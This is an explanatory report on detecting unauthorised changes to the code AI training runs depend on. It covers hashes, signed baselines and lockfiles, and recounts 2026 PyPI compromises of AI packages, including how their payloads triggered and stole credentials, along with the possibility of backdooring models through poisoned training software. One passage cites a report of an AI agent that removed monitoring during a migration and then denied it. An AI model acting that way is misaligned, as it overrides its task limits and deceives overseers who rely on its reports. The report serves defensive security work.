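# Detecting tampered dependencies in AI training pipelines and halting training before they run

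## What code a training run depends on, and what counts as an unauthorised change

Training a large AI model means running one program on hundreds or thousands of processors at once, often for weeks. The team that trains the model writes only a small part of that program. Any code that a training run executes but that its team did not write for that run is a dependency. Dependencies include open-source Python packages, numerical libraries from chip makers, compilers, the operating system and graphics processor (GPU) drivers. Anyone who can alter a dependency can run their own code inside the training cluster, alongside the model's weights and the passwords the job uses. Detecting such alterations, and refusing to start or continue training while one is unexplained, is part of software supply-chain security, the field concerned with how software reaches the machines that run it.

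Before today's models existed, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that machine-learning developers share tools, pretrained models and datasets, and have little ability to check whether anyone has tampered with them.

### The layers of a training job

NVIDIA's *Stage 0* describes how to run one training job, for the 550-billion-parameter language model Nemotron 3 Ultra. By default, the job uses 96 machines with eight GPUs each, or 768 in all. An engineer types a single command, and a launcher called torchrun starts the training script on every machine. The script runs inside a container, a packaged file system that holds the script and most of what it needs. NVIDIA supplies a recipe for building this container rather than a finished one. The recipe builds a development branch of a training library on top of a ready-made base image, and the result is stored in a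 cache folder in the user's home directory.

The training script imports Python packages, which import others. Many packages include compiled extensions, which are machine code built from C++ or from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. A person reading the Python files will not see this code. The extensions in turn rely on large shared libraries. NVIDIA's *PyG Release 26.03* lists the contents of one 2026 training container, including Ubuntu 24.04, Python 3.12, CUDA 13.2, cuDNN for neural-network operations and NCCL for moving data between GPUs. The container also includes JupyterLab, an interactive notebook server that a training job does not need.

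Some of the code is generated only after the job starts. Compilers often produce kernels, the programs that run on GPUs, directly on the training machines. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese frontier model, describes an architecture that would have needed hundreds of small operators. The developers replaced most of them with fused kernels written in TileLang, a specialised language whose compiler also generates the code that launches each kernel. Published lists of releases do not include kernels generated this way, but a team can check the compiler, its inputs, and the folder where finished kernels are stored for reuse.

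A check of the container misses the layers outside it. NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.04* lists the GPU driver as a separate requirement because the driver belongs to the host machine. AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.11 (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260725* (2026), a ready-made machine image from Amazon's cloud, supplies the host's software: the operating system, version 6.17.0-1019 of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, unrelated to GPU kernels), NVIDIA driver 595.71.05, and containerd 2.2.6, which starts containers. Firmware sits below the operating system. It is the code stored on the mainboard, the GPUs and the network cards, and some of it runs before the operating system does.

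Code can also arrive with a model. A team that fine-tunes an existing model downloads its files from a hub such as Hugging Face, and some repositories include Python files that define an unusual architecture. If the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting, the loading library imports those files and runs them with the same rights as any other local program. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including the one for DeepSeek-R1, a very widely copied model.

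*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) provides the nearest measurement of how much code a training run depends on. It covers 48 open-source projects with documented production use, chosen so that every role in an AI system had at least one, and follows their dependencies through each language's package manager. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages (packages that other packages pull in). The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, of which 51 million are shared infrastructure such as container tools and monitoring. The packages they depend on contain another 309 million lines, nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

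The figure is only a rough estimate for one training run. The 48 projects include code for data collection and serving, which a training run doesn't need, and the count leaves out GPU drivers and the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects. Its order of magnitude still shows that one reviewer could not read all the code, which would take 392 years at 500 lines an hour and 2,000 hours a year.

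### Hashes, signatures and the approved baseline

Comparing code is far cheaper than reading it. The basic tool is the hash, or digest: a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's exact bytes. The common method SHA-256 always gives 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. Two lines of text that differ in one letter, from the examples in CiphersOnline's *SHA-256 Hash Generator*, have these hashes:

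```
hello world
b94d27b9934d3e08a52e52d7da7dabfac484efe37a5380ee9088f7ace2efcde9

Hello world
64ec88ca00b268e5ba1a35678a1b5316d212f4f366b2477232534a8aeca37f3c
```

Two different files could in principle share a hash, but with 2^256 possible values the chance of an accidental match is negligible. Comparing hashes reveals that a file has changed but not how large the change is or what it does, so a corrected spelling mistake looks the same as a planted back door.

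A few other terms recur in any account of these checks.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Proof that the holder of a secret key approved these exact bytes | A maintainer signs a release, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it |
| Lockfile | A list of every package a project installs, with exact versions and the hash of each archive | The installer rejects an archive whose hash differs from the listed one |
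| Container digest | The hash that identifies one exact container image | The label "nemo:26.04.01" can move to a new image; a digest cannot |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the model and optimiser state from which training can resume | After a crash at step 10,050, the job restarts from the copy of step 10,000 |
| Measurement | Recording the hash of code that a machine loads | An unknown driver loads, and its hash goes into the log |
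| Enforcement | Refusing to load code whose hash nobody has approved | The unknown driver does not load |
| Failing closed | Stopping or refusing when a check fails or cannot finish | The server with the approved list is unreachable, so the job does not start |

The approved baseline is the signed list of hashes of all code that a given training run may execute. An unauthorised change is any difference between the code present and that baseline, or any change to the baseline made without the required approval. The definition includes changes to the baseline because someone who can add a hash to it unnoticed can make tampered code pass the check.

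### Where a change can enter, and who can make it

A dependency can be changed at any of four points on its way to a GPU: the upstream source code, the build and release process, the registry or mirror that distributes the package, and the training organisation's own storage, images and caches. SLSA, an open specification for protecting software along this route, divides it into more steps, and SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives a known example for most of them.

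Attackers can change the source code directly, as when intruders broke into the code server of the PHP language and added two malicious commits. They can also tamper with a release without changing its source. The attackers of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, put an implant in its build platform that inserted malicious behaviour into every build, so a reviewer of the source would have found nothing. Packages can also be altered during distribution. A researcher who ran mirrors of several popular registries showed that a mirror's operator could have served altered packages. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces a file in an organisation's local model cache. The copy on the hub remains untouched, and every later load runs the attacker's version without any network traffic.

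Which checks can catch a tampered dependency depends on where the tampering happens. A hash in a lockfile catches a mirror that swaps an archive, but it does not help if the maintainer's release was already compromised when the team recorded the hash. A check at download time misses later changes to the cached copy. SLSA notes that each dependency has its own entry points, as does everything it depends on. A training run with thousands of packages therefore relies on thousands of source repositories and release processes, nearly all controlled by others, while the organisation controls only its storage, images and caches.

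Formal guidance on source code has been uneven. An earlier edition of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* left threats to source code for a future version of the specification. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November of that year, added a track for how people write, review and manage source code.

An outsider usually uses stolen credentials, such as those for a maintainer's account, so that users who trust the account accept the altered code. An insider, in SLSA's terms, is an authorised person who introduces an unauthorised change. AI agents that edit pipeline code can also make changes nobody asked for. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to migrate a program, removed the program's monitoring component, and then denied having done so. In all these cases, the account making the change may well have permission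 to make it, so access logs alone will look normal and each change needs its own approval.

### Updates, drift and tampering

Most differences that a hash check finds will have innocent causes. For example, AWS's *Deep Learning OSS Nvidia Driver AMI GPU PyTorch 2.11 (Ubuntu 24.04) 20260523* (2026) is an earlier version of the July 2026 Amazon image. Their names differ only in the date, and both contain the same GPU driver and PyTorch version. But the May image has Linux kernel build 1015 and containerd 2.2.4, while the July image has kernel build 1019 and containerd 2.2.6. A cluster that uses both images will show operating system mismatches even if nobody has tampered with it.

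Strange behaviour during training does not point to an attacker either. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes training at ByteDance, where the software changes quickly and where bugs and hardware glitches can corrupt a computation silently and surface much later. The tool compares two runs bit by bit to find where they first differ. It diagnosed more than twenty production issues, including timing errors in kernels and hardware corruption that existing checks had missed.

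In an approved update, somebody with the authority changes the baseline first, and the machines are then updated to match. An accidental difference or a tampered file appears on a machine while the baseline stays the same, and nobody can reliably tell the two apart at the moment of detection. The definition of an unauthorised change therefore leaves out intent. A machine with last month's Linux kernel build fails the check, and people work out afterwards whether the cause was neglect or an attack. This leads to false alarms, and a team that lets its machines drift from the baseline will have a lot of them.

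### Theft and alteration

Tampered code can steal from the training machine or alter the model itself. A training machine holds cloud credentials, access keys and the model's weights, and code that runs there for a few seconds can copy the keys out, in some cases as soon as Python starts. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* uses the term "software poisoning" for an attack that maliciously alters software components used to train a model. Such an attack might give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger.

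Code that steals keys or model weights finishes almost as soon as it runs, so halting the job an hour later does not undo the theft. The team can replace stolen keys, but it cannot recall stolen weights. The model itself may be sound, so evaluating it will not reveal the theft. Code that alters the model acts through the training steps that follow the change, and a team that knows when the change happened can often undo it by going back to an earlier checkpoint. But such code need not send anything over the network, and the job may appear to run normally throughout.

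### Why nobody can simply check the finished model

If the same source and build environment always produce the same bytes, an independent party can check ordinary software for tampering by rebuilding it and comparing hashes. Trained models have no such test, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines normally end with different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus call this lack of a test the "verifiability gap".

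The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order in which numbers are added affects the last digits of the sum. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A GPU adds long columns of numbers in parallel. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes most non-determinism in training to the order of these sums, often because many groups of threads add to the same memory cell in whatever order they arrive. Every training step starts from the result of the one before, so the tiny differences compound over millions of steps. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, treats repeating a run's course from a seed and reproducing it bit for bit as separate goals.

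A team that retrains a model and gets a different hash can't tell from that whether anything was tampered with. A checkpoint's hash shows only that the file is the one the cluster wrote. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who controls the training cluster, where the backdoored checkpoint has valid signed records because the legitimate system produced it.

Their claim that training is also "inherently non-reproducible" is now too strong. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with a fixed order for every sum, the data and the exchange of results between machines. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and check the result bit for bit against the published hashes. On six machines, this training ran about 5 times slower than an optimised version of the same recipe. With a hash of the whole training state at every step,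 as in the actual run, it was 6.7 times slower, going by their throughput figures (169,400 tokens a second against 1,136,000).

Partial versions add less overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* reports deterministic training kernels with minimal overhead on a frontier model, mainly as an aid to debugging. For running models rather than training them, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that a fixed order reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that exact repetition is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit, though its evidence also comes from running models. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes for the steps that repeat exactly, such as preparing the data, and signed evidence of the procedure for the training step in between.

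Even if a training run could be repeated exactly, its dependencies would still need to be checked. If the replay uses the same tampered library as the original run, it produces the same tampered weights and the hashes match. Matching hashes are evidence of an untampered run only if the auditor already knows that the replay used the approved code. The comparison also happens after the step has run, which is too late to stop tampered code from stealing keys. The inputs to a run therefore need to be checked before it starts, and the machines need to be checked while they train.

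## How tampered AI packages reached users, and who noticed

In 2026, attackers published tampered versions of at least six Python packages that AI developers use. Each appeared under the package's real name on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry that Python installers use by default. PyPI's *Incident Report* contrasts this with most malware on the registry, which arrives as new packages, often with names that imitate well-known ones. A team that already used one of the affected packages could get the tampered code just by installing the newest version.

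### Earlier cases

In late December 2022, people who installed the nightly test build of PyTorch on Linux received a malicious package called torchtriton. PyTorch hosted a genuine package of that name on its own server but had not registered the name on PyPI, so an outsider did. The installer took PyPI's copy when both had one. The false package read SSH keys and other files from the user's home directory and sent them out disguised as DNS lookups. It stayed up for about five days and was downloaded more than 2,300 times. PyTorch's developers then renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. An installer that accepted only packages matching recorded hashes would have rejected the false one.

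The xz backdoor of 2024 took far more preparation. A contributor to XZ Utils, a compression library found in most Linux systems, spent about two years earning its maintainer's trust before putting a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. It let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service, SSH. The payload was in the public repository, disguised as test files, but the build script that activated it was only in the release archives, from which Linux distributions build their packages. Comparing the archives with the repository would have revealed the extra script. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to the library and published the finding five weeks after the first bad release.

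In December 2024, attackers tampered with Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. According to Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, they first compromised the project's automated workflows on GitHub and later used its PyPI publishing token. The four affected versions ran a cryptocurrency miner, which users could notice from the load on their processors.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

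LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to language models from many providers and, according to PyPI, is installed 15 to 20 million times a week. The attack on it began with another project, Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. On 19 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a tampered version of Trivy. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that they also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service. A project that used the label of an old, trusted version could therefore receive the attackers' code.

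LiteLLM's automated build ran the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. According to the company's account of the incident, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the scanner shared an environment with the other build steps. Long-lived publishing credentials, including those for PyPI, were stored there in environment variables, so any program in the build could read them. On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither version had a matching release in the project's GitHub repository.

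Both versions carried the same payload. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a background service that downloaded and ran any further programs the attackers supplied. On a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across machines, it tried to install itself on every machine.

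The two versions triggered the payload differently. In 1.82.7, it ran when a program imported the library's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 added a file named `litellm_init.pth`. Python looks for files with this ending every time it starts and executes any line in them that begins with `import`. On a machine with 1.82.8 installed, the next Python program to start launched the malware, even if that program never used LiteLLM. Datadog's comparison of the files is more exact about these triggers than PyPI's summary, which describes the malware as running on installation.

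A mistake in this trigger gave the attack away. The line in the `.pth` file started another Python process to carry out the theft. As that process started, it read the same file and launched another, which did the same. The number of processes grew exponentially until the machine ran out of resources. FutureSearch, the company that found the attack, described this growth as a bug in the malware in its public notice, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

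Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, forwarded the official advisory to a public security mailing list the next day. The advisory credits Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, which builds AI research tools. McMahon got LiteLLM indirectly, through a code editor plugin that depended on it without a fixed version. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload, the editor started the plugin and downloaded the newest release. A separate project on the same laptop restricted LiteLLM to older versions and was not affected.

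FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) records that some 11,000 processes were running by 11:09, and McMahon forced a restart. The malware had begun to install its background service two minutes earlier, but the service's file was still empty. McMahon then asked an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, to find the cause. It first attributed the processes to ordinary developer tools and wrote that the pattern was not malware, but at 11:40 it identified the tampered package. At 11:58, a fresh download inside an isolated container confirmed that PyPI was still distributing the package, and McMahon wrote to PyPI's security team. Later that day, after the first clean-up had deleted the known copies, McMahon reopened the editor and triggered the malicious package again.

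InfoQ (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, thought the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug. Version 1.82.7 offers some support for this. It had no `.pth` file and caused no crash, and FutureSearch added it to its notice only at 12:30, after investigating 1.82.8, even though 1.82.7 had been available for longer. But later attacks in 2026 were discovered within hours without crashing anyone's machine, so the extra delay might have been hours rather than months.

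PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the tampered versions and received 13 reports from users. The first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI took another 1 hour 12 minutes to quarantine the project, which stops people from installing it, for a rounded total of 2 hours 32 minutes.

These figures also give an estimate of how many users take whatever version is newest. The 119,000 downloads over 152 minutes come to about 780 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual rate of roughly 1,700. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned, meaning they named no exact version. The download count isn't a count of victims, since automated builds fetch the same package many times, but the unpinned share shows how widely a bad release can spread in its first hours. A faster response would have prevented only some of the downloads, because about 62,000 had already taken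 place before anyone reported the package, assuming an even rate.

Dholakia and Jaff say the uploads stayed on PyPI for only about 40 minutes. That conflicts with McMahon's download at 11:58, more than an hour after both uploads. PyPI's longer figure fits the other records. Counting from 10:39 puts the first report at 11:58, the same minute McMahon wrote.

Teams that had pinned their dependencies to specific versions before the attack were safe. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the project's official container image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies. LiteLLM could have prevented the theft of its publishing credentials by pinning the Trivy scanner to an exact hash or by not giving Trivy access to those credentials.

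### Telnyx, three days later

On 27 March, the same campaign reached Telnyx, a library for telephone services. It isn't an AI package, but the exposed credentials again came from the Trivy compromise, and the malware encrypted stolen data with the same public key as the LiteLLM attack. Versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 ran malicious code as soon as a program imported the package. The code downloaded what looked like a sound file and extracted a second program hidden in the audio data. A reviewer who read only the package would have seen the download but not the code that stole the data.

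PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 45 minutes and quarantined the project 1 hour 57 minutes later, so the tampered versions were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from trusted security researchers, and enough of them triggered an automatic quarantine. The response still took longer than it did for LiteLLM. An automatic quarantine depends on enough trusted reporters having looked at the package, and a less popular package has fewer users who might notice a problem.

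### Xinference, PyTorch Lightning and mistralai

The attackers used simpler triggers in the spring. Satou (2026), in *TeamPCP strikes again*, found malicious code in versions 2.6.0, 2.6.1 and 2.6.2 of Xinference, a library for running models on one's own servers. The code was in the first file that Python reads when a program imports the package. It started a hidden background process, searched the machine for secrets and uploaded them. It had no bug that caused crashes and left nothing behind to run later, but users still noticed it. One reported on GitHub that something on the machine was searching through files for passwords, and the maintainers withdrew the three versions.

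It is less clear who carried out the attack. The payload carried the signature of TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, but the group denied involvement and blamed an imitator. Given the earlier cases, Satou thinks the attacker probably used stolen publishing credentials, but this is unconfirmed.

Of the packages on this list, PyTorch Lightning is the closest to model training. It supplies the training loop, the code that feeds data to the model and updates its weights, so that researchers don't have to write their own. On 30 April, attackers published version 2.6.2 and, 13 minutes later, version 2.6.3. Both stole credentials when a program imported the package. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) reports that the malware also used stolen tokens to publish tampered versions of any repository the tokens gave access to. A large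 training job usually starts one Python process per GPU, and each process imports the library, so a 768-GPU job would launch the malware 768 times before the first training step.

Costa (2026), in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, reports that the attackers bypassed the project's build pipeline. GitHub had no release for either version, and a different machine had built the packages. PyPI quarantined them within hours. In its advisory, *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), OSV told users to go back to version 2.6.1 and rebuild affected systems from a known clean state. It also told them to replace every exposed credential, since the stolen keys would still be valid after going back to 2.6.1.

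On 11 May the security company Aikido discovered a much wider attack, involving malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One of the Python packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the official library for using the French company Mistral AI's models. According to Microsoft's description, which Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduced, the injected code was again in a file that runs on import. The code downloaded a file called `transformers.pyz`, a name that suggests a well-known AI library, and on Linux launched a second program from that file.

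LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, so its users asked whether they were at risk. Jensen, Dholakia and colleagues (2026) explained that LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly over the web and never installs or imports the mistralai package. Projects don't need to check packages they don't install, so removing extras such as the notebook server from a training container leaves fewer packages to check.

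### Microsoft's Agent Framework

The most recent case, from November, involved Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, which has about 190,000 downloads a month. On the 17th, attackers uploaded version 1.26.1 to PyPI at 20:35 UTC. *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026), which draws on an analysis by the security firm StepSecurity, reports that PyPI quarantined that version at 21:06. The attackers still had access, and two minutes later they uploaded 1.26.2, which PyPI blocked at 21:16.

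Like LiteLLM 1.82.8, both versions used a `.pth` file to run whenever Python started. They searched for credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for automated build systems, and their file names suggested routine usage statistics. Version 1.26.2 changed the file names and searched more widely. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) warns that a search for only the file names from 1.26.1 would miss 1.26.2. A list of known bad files is out of date as soon as an attacker renames one, but a comparison with approved hashes would flag both versions.

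Read also noticed several differences from a normal release. The GitHub repository had no release numbered 1.26.1, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes a ready-to-install archive together with a source archive and a matching core package, but the attackers had uploaded only the ready-to-install archive, which still required version 1.26.0 of the core package. These signs suggest that someone uploaded the archive directly to PyPI. StepSecurity reported that a new maintainer account had appeared shortly beforehand, but no other source had confirmed this when Cornelißen wrote. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes that Microsoft had not said how the attack happened five days after it.

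The damage was probably limited. The two versions were available for a total of 39 minutes. Nobody has published the number of downloads, but at the usual rate of about 41,000 a week it would be roughly 160, or about 70 if the share of downloads without a pinned version was similar to LiteLLM's. The attackers sent the stolen data to a free web service that stores only a limited number of messages, and Read confirmed that it captured at most 50. One machine could have sent several of these, because the malware ran every time Python started, but even one message could contain working keys to a company's cloud.

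According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, a loose requirement such as "version 1.26 or later" was enough to install the malware if a build ran in that window. Cornelißen adds that pinning an exact version, using a lockfile with hashes, or using an environment built earlier and not updated since would have protected a team.

The `.pth` trigger also makes it dangerous to investigate a suspect machine in the usual way. StepSecurity advised against running any Python on it, even the installer's command for showing a package's details, because this would start the malware again. Similarly, on a training cluster, a check written in Python that runs inside the training environment would start the malware before reaching its own first line.

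### What the attacks had in common

All six packages had valid names and an established user base. Their malicious code ran on import or when Python started, so in a training job it would run before the first training step.

Where investigators know how the attackers got in, it was mostly with stolen publishing credentials. PyPI describes a cycle in which the malware steals tokens from developers' machines and the attackers use these to tamper with the next package. In the March attack on LiteLLM and the attacks on Lightning and Agent Framework, the tampered version on PyPI had no counterpart on GitHub. An automatic comparison of the two would have caught all three attacks immediately. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it would have missed the tampered LiteLLM version of October 2026, which the project's own release pipeline built, signed and published.

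In several of these cases, the first to notice was someone outside the project, such as a user whose laptop froze, a user who saw password searches, or a security company. In the 2026 attacks with published times, the tampered versions were available for less than four hours. A team that waits a few days before installing new versions would have avoided them without detecting anything itself. Such a delay would not have kept out the xz backdoor, which stayed undetected for weeks longer.

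These attacks were discovered quickly, but tampering in general may not be, because a list of known attacks can include only those that somebody noticed. LiteLLM's malware crashed machines, the xz backdoor slowed logins, and the tampered Ultralytics package used up processor time. The credential thieves had to read sensitive files and send data out, which is behaviour that security companies look for.

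The published analyses of these attacks describe stolen credentials, a cryptocurrency miner and a login backdoor, but not a trained model that an attacker altered through a dependency. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a tampered library that slightly changed how training examples are selected or how the model's errors are scored would show none of the signs that exposed these attacks. The organisation training the model might be the only one able to notice, and repeating the run would not establish whether tampering had occurred. An organisation that did find tampering would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

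The attackers also had the means to edit training code. LiteLLM's background service could run any program they sent it, and an analysis of the original package cannot show what the service later delivered to a particular machine. Stolen keys to a company's storage would let them make the same kind of change without further malware.

In the table, a dash means that the accounts of the case give no answer.

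| Package and date | What changed | Where it entered | Available for; downloads | Who noticed, and how | Check that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, Dec 2022 | False package stole files | Unregistered name on PyPI | About 5 days; over 2,300 | – | Recorded hashes |
| xz, 2024 | Backdoor in remote login | Release archives, by a trusted maintainer | 5 weeks; – | Outside engineer, from slow logins | Comparing archive with repository |
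| Ultralytics, Dec 2024 | Cryptocurrency miner | GitHub workflows, then PyPI token | – | Users, from processor load | Lockfile with hashes from before the attack |
| LiteLLM, Mar 2026 | Credential theft on import or Python start | PyPI credentials stolen through Trivy | 2 h 32 min; over 119,000 | Outside engineer, from a crashed laptop | Earlier lockfile; comparing PyPI with GitHub |
| Telnyx, Mar 2026 | Credential theft on import | Credentials exposed through Trivy | 3 h 42 min; – | Trusted reporters | Earlier lockfile; waiting a few days |
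| xinference, Apr 2026 | Credential theft on import | Unconfirmed | – | Users, from searches for passwords | Earlier lockfile |
| PyTorch Lightning, Apr 2026 | Credential theft on import | Direct upload, bypassing the build pipeline | Hours; – | – | Earlier lockfile; comparing PyPI with GitHub |
| mistralai, May 2026 | Code on import that fetched a second program | – | – | Aikido, a security company | Earlier lockfile |
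| LiteLLM, Oct 2026 | Credential theft and remote control | The project's own release pipeline | – | – | Earlier lockfile; a signature check would have passed it |
| Agent Framework, Nov 2026 | Credential theft on Python start | Probably direct upload; cause unconfirmed | 39 min; – | Four security companies analysed it | Earlier lockfile; comparing PyPI with GitHub |

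## Deciding which code is approved and recording it

A lockfile written before the 2026 attacks would have kept out the tampered packages, but it covers only what the package installer handles, so the approved baseline also has to list everything else a run executes. To make the baseline, a team chooses exact versions, copies them to storage it controls, builds the container from those copies, and has two people approve the hashes of the result.

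### Choosing exact versions once

Developers usually state their requirements loosely, for example "NumPy 2 or later". Resolution turns such requirements into exact versions of every package, including those that other packages need. The installer uv picks the newest version that fits unless told otherwise, as its maker explains in Astral's *Resolution*. Two engineers who resolve the same requirements a day apart can therefore get different code. One person should resolve once and write the result to a lockfile, and everyone else should install from that file. In the format that pip, Python's standard installer, reads, an entry looks like this:

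```
numpy==2.2.3 \
    --hash=sha256:3b787adbf04b0db1967798dba8da1af07e387908ed1553a0d6e74c084d1ceafe
```

Some teams save the output of `pip freeze` instead. PyPI warns that this is not a lockfile, because it contains names and versions but no hashes. A mirror could supply a different file labelled NumPy 2.2.3, and the installer would accept it.

pip insists on hashes when the user turns on `--require-hashes`. According to pip's *Secure installs*, the installation then fails if any package lacks a hash or an exact version, or if the file leaves out an indirect dependency. The hash that PyPI sends with each download doesn't count, since it comes from the same remote server as the package. pip also advises refusing source archives, which can run their own code during installation. Version 26.2 added an option, `--no-require-hashes`, that checks only the packages that have hashes. Reviewers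 should ask why a build script contains it.

A newer lockfile format, `pylock.toml`, is meant to work with any installer. The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* requires at least one hash for every archive, and installers must check it. They must not switch to a different archive based on what the server offers at install time. For code from a Git repository, the file records the exact commit. For a package installed from a local folder, it records only a path, so the folder's contents can change without causing a hash mismatch.

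uv's own lockfile includes hashes too, but the protection depends on the command. As Astral's *Locking and syncing* explains, `uv run` brings an outdated lockfile up to date before it starts a program. An engineer who edits the requirements and then launches a job this way changes the list of code in the act of running it. With `--locked`, uv stops with an error instead. With `--frozen`, it uses the lockfile as it stands, without checking that it still matches the requirements. The command `uv sync` removes packages that the lockfile doesn't list, whereas `uv run` leaves them installed. uv's source code, which Astral publishes, also has a default setting that checks a hash where there is one and ignores a missing one. A comparison in Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* lists uv, as of March 2026, among the tools that do not lock local or source-only packages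 by hash.

### From archives to a signed list

The team then copies the listed archives to an internal mirror, its own package server. pip's documentation describes hash checking as a labour-saving alternative to such a server, but notes that hash checking does not keep packages available. This matters in a long training run, because a replacement machine added in the sixth week needs the same archives even if PyPI has since removed them.

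A mirror also lets a training team decide whether to approve a new release before anyone on the team installs it. Nesbitt, who surveyed how package managers delay new releases, points out that a package on PyPI can be installed worldwide within seconds of its upload. In Linux distributions such as Fedora, a maintainer first reviews a new version and sends it through a separate build. A mirror adds a similar step only if somebody chooses which files to copy to it. Many package servers instead fetch whatever a user requests from PyPI and keep a copy, which adds no review.

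The container build takes its base image by digest and its packages from the mirror, with internet access switched off. Any step that tries to download something else fails, which reveals a dependency missing from the list. The finished container also must not install anything when it starts. In *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026), the security company Semgrep describes making this mistake while moving a service to uv. An AI coding assistant had left the service reinstalling its packages at every start. Automated tests passed, and the company noticed only because the container was read-only and the service crashed. In a writable container with internet access, the reinstallation could have gone unnoticed.

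A container image's digest is the hash of a document that lists the hashes of its layers, so changing any file in the image changes the digest. Building the same image twice usually gives different digests, because details such as file timestamps differ. The team should approve the image it built and distribute that one, instead of rebuilding from the same recipe later.

The archive hashes in the lockfile are of little use for checking a running machine, because the installer has already unpacked the archives. Each Python package does come with a file called RECORD that lists hashes of its contents, but anyone who can change the package can change RECORD as well. The team therefore hashes every file in the finished image, using a separate machine that reads the image without starting its Python. A few lines of the resulting baseline might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

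```
baseline 14
image    sha256:a60f...17bb   training container
file     sha256:41c7...e9d2   site-packages/numpy/__init__.py   numpy 2.2.3
module   sha256:7d05...c3f8   nvidia.ko                         driver 595.71.05
signed   J. Doe, R. Roe
```

A list of every file in a container with 200,000 files takes up 30 megabytes at about 150 bytes a line, which any machine can hold. The list has to be complete so that any file not on it can be flagged. Checking only the listed files would miss an added one, such as the `.pth` file in LiteLLM 1.82.8.

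A person can't check 200,000 hashes by reading them, so a second approver can download the archives independently, repeat the installation on another machine and compare the two lists of hashes. If malware on the first build machine altered a file, the lists will differ. Both approvers also review what changed since the previous baseline, then sign the whole list.

### Approved code can still be malicious

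A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but the file may have been unsafe from the start. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *how to pin dependencies with hashes in uv* notes that a malicious version that an attacker publishes through the normal channel matches its own hash. If a team with a loose requirement for LiteLLM had resolved its dependencies at 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026, its lockfile would have recorded the hash of the tampered version 1.82.8. Two people might then have signed the lockfile, and every later check would have passed.

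PyPI stopped distributing the tampered versions that afternoon, but an internal mirror would have kept supplying any copies it had. The team therefore has to keep checking its baseline against public lists of known malware. uv has a trial feature, off by default, that checks packages against the OSV database before each installation and stops if it finds a match. If the cluster has no internet access, the team has to run the check elsewhere, on a copy of the baseline.

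Hashes also don't cover what approved code downloads when it runs. Astral pins every step of its build workflows by hash, including steps that other steps call, but considers this insufficient.

So the decision to approve a version needs its own safeguards. A team can wait before adopting the version and can examine what changed.

### Waiting before adopting a release

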